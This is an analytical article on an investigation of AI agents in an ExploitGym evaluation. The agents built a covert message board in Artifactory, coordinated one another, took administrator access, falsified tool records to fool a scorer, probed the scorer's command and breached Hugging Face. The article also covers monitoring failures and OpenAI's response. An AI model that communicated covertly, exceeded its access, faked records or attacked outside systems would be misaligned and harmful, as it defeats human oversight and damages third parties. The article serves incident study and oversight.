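The two reports' agreement is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and drew on the team's findings for its own report. The reports also differ on some details. For example, Wijk and colleagues wrote that 38148c found two working credentials, while OpenAI counted 14.

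They also disagree by seven hours about when the message board began. OpenAI dates the first message, written as a folder name, to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the founding of the main board to about 23:00. Wijk and colleagues say the founding agent, PHASEONE10841, had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create folders, and had made several as tests. OpenAI's first "message" may have been one of these tests. Artifactory's log would record a new folder whether it was a test or a message, so the agent's reasoning text would be the best evidence of whether it was trying to communicate.

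### PHASEONE[big], a coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message on the main board, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself as PHASEONE[big]. ("Big" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI removed before publication.) The new agent had much more computing budget left, so the founder handed over its notes.

PHASEONE[big] soon began to organise the other agents, reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, mostly for projects meant to make cheating appear legitimate. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier.

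Agents that accepted assignments from PHASEONE[big] often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Even so, the result suggests that counting only the coordinator's own messages would underestimate its influence, since an agent three steps down the chain might never have exchanged a message with it.

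One project shows how hard it would be to name a single responsible agent. Agent 49903 suggested that agents leave behind a small program to report on the scorer after their run ended. It prepared one but removed it to avoid the risk of failing its task. Other agents showed that the idea worked, but interest then faded. PHASEONE[big] later read their reports and assigned new agents to continue. These recruited others that had little budget left and therefore less to lose. One recruit, URI23816B, revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, with technical help from at least half a dozen agents. The idea, the decision to revive it, the recruitment and the successful attempt all came from different agents, but the benchmarks for failure attribution would require an investigator to choose one.

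The search for credentials in the attack on Hugging Face began with PHASEONE10841, and the agents that organised the intrusion included JAN183411 and one called LILY. PHASEONE[big] was the best-known coordinator but not a main one in this attack, so an investigator who assumed it had directed the attack would have blamed the wrong agent. PHASEONE[big] joined later with some assignments of its own, in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and apparently stopped pursuing this when other agents found no connection.

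The names on the board were also weak evidence of who had written what, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which let others check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signed messages were a tiny share of the total, so the investigators relied on the transcripts to show that a name usually belonged to one agent.

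### Missing and falsified records

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Sometimes an agent's environment reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of its transcript and memory but left the messages it had posted on the board. One agent wrote two of the 100 sampled messages during a period erased this way. Its later reasoning text mentioned messages under its name that it didn't remember writing. Some other transcripts seem to have been cut off early, for unknown reasons.

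More worryingly, at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool records. A transcript might show a different command from the one the agent had run, or a result that the command had never produced. The agents developed these techniques to deceive a scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people.

All the falsifications the team found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but acknowledge that a successful falsification might leave no trace. The AI classifier they used for the search also missed some known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841. The true share is therefore probably above 7%.

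OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs are different from the transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues. But neither report says that they are, and Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scorer of the kind the agents feared would have read transcripts like the ones they were given. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their agreed scope.

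There is less reason to doubt the message board. Agents sometimes tried to delete or edit entries, but the team never saw an attempt succeed. But OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran it. The team had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, so they couldn't rule out that agents had changed entries.

### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

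Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens, or a little over two million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read each one. Reading all 1,300 would take almost a century of full-time work.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. Some searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, such as attempts to deceive people or warn them. Others read the most striking examples and wrote reports. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and raised the team's processing limit to 400 million tokens a minute.

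The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and they made mistakes that the team sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another agent to review the case, it suggested the third agent might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the submission.

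Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could check only part of its work, because the original messages were hard to understand without a lot of context. They read some passages themselves, but the analysis agents had usually picked which ones.

The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the attack, although about 5% of the agents involved had run on the same model. The team didn't notice it lying, but said they weren't confident they would have. Repeating some of the searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to send it unredacted transcripts.

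Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack code it needed to submit. So it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own computers. According to Hugging Face, AI analysis reduced days of work to hours.

Despite the errors, the main findings of Wijk and colleagues deserve a fair amount of confidence. The evidence that the board existed doesn't depend on an AI's judgement, and the team's times for the main steps of the attack closely match OpenAI's. The claims about the agents' motives and the sophistication of their cooperation are less certain. The researchers worry that their analysis agents made the cooperation sound more impressive than it was.

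### The warnings of 27 June and 5 July

OpenAI's staff had found evidence of unauthorised communication before the attack. In late May, around the time agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory.

The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning for open network connections. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

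The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating another alert found an unauthorised user account and programs that could run commands, and concluded that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control. This time OpenAI acted quickly, taking the service offline, preserving its storage, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the routes they had used. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Evaluations restarted on 7 July on a newly built copy of the service, and agents were exchanging messages through it within about a day.

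OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or appreciate its significance, when they dealt with the July compromise. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, so a lack of evidence doesn't fully explain this. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the information failed to reach those leaders or reached them in a form that didn't convey its importance.

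OpenAI's response on 5 July suggests that it treated the event mainly as a break-in through faulty software. Fixing the flaw was a sensible response to that problem, but it left the agents just as ready to communicate and look for other flaws. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes in a package store could reasonably have regarded it as a curiosity if nobody had told them to escalate such behaviour.

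OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of reasoning text. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore be more important than the expanded monitoring. Under the rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

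OpenAI is the only source for most of this history. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that their investigation would not cover the company's response, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They understood that the switch to a new copy of Artifactory had erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI had preserved the old storage, so some of those messages may survive, but no outsider has reported examining them.

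Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asks in the same post why American authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A prosecutor would probably need to know what OpenAI's staff understood in June and early July. The 1,300 transcripts don't show this, because they are records of what the agents did.

### What the case can't test

OpenAI intended these agents to work alone, so the case provides little evidence about systems in which an orchestrator delegates work by design. Such a system would normally record which agent started which, and what instruction it gave. Here there were no parent agents or official roles, so the investigators had to work out from thousands of messages which agent had assigned what.

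OpenAI has an approved tool that lets a model start sub-agents and exchange information with them. The company believes that training with this tool encouraged agents to look for ways to collaborate even when the tool wasn't available. But the agents in this case communicated through a store for software packages, so their behaviour can't show how complete the approved tool's records would have been, or how often an orchestrator using it would leave something important out of an instruction.

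The case confirms that agents can influence one another through shared storage that nobody designed for communication, and that a victim may not be able to tell how many agents are attacking it. It also shows that a search for signs of harm can miss most of the relevant agents. These findings probably apply to systems designed to use multiple agents too, since those agents often share files and databases.

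The investigation did not test replay. By the time the team arrived, OpenAI had shut down the research model that had run about 95% of the agents in the attack, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution after the attack, but it meant that nobody could remove, say, the message that invited an agent to join and then rerun the agent. Even with the model, repeating a run of 1,200 agents that were constantly reading one another's messages would have been extremely difficult.

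OpenAI did run a more limited experiment, using a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model worked with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. This is evidence that the stripped-down test conditions contributed to the attack, but it doesn't show what would have happened in July, when the agents also had a message board and hundreds of other agents urging them on.

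The case fits awkwardly on the scale of evidence proposed by Sardianos and colleagues. Two separately controlled organisations had matching records, which the scale requires only at its highest tier. But nobody had sealed the records in advance or tested a cause by rerunning the system, so a strict reading would put the investigation at the lowest tier, where the evidence supports only hypotheses. That rating seems too low for the basic facts, such as which company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is about right for explanations of why so many of them joined in.
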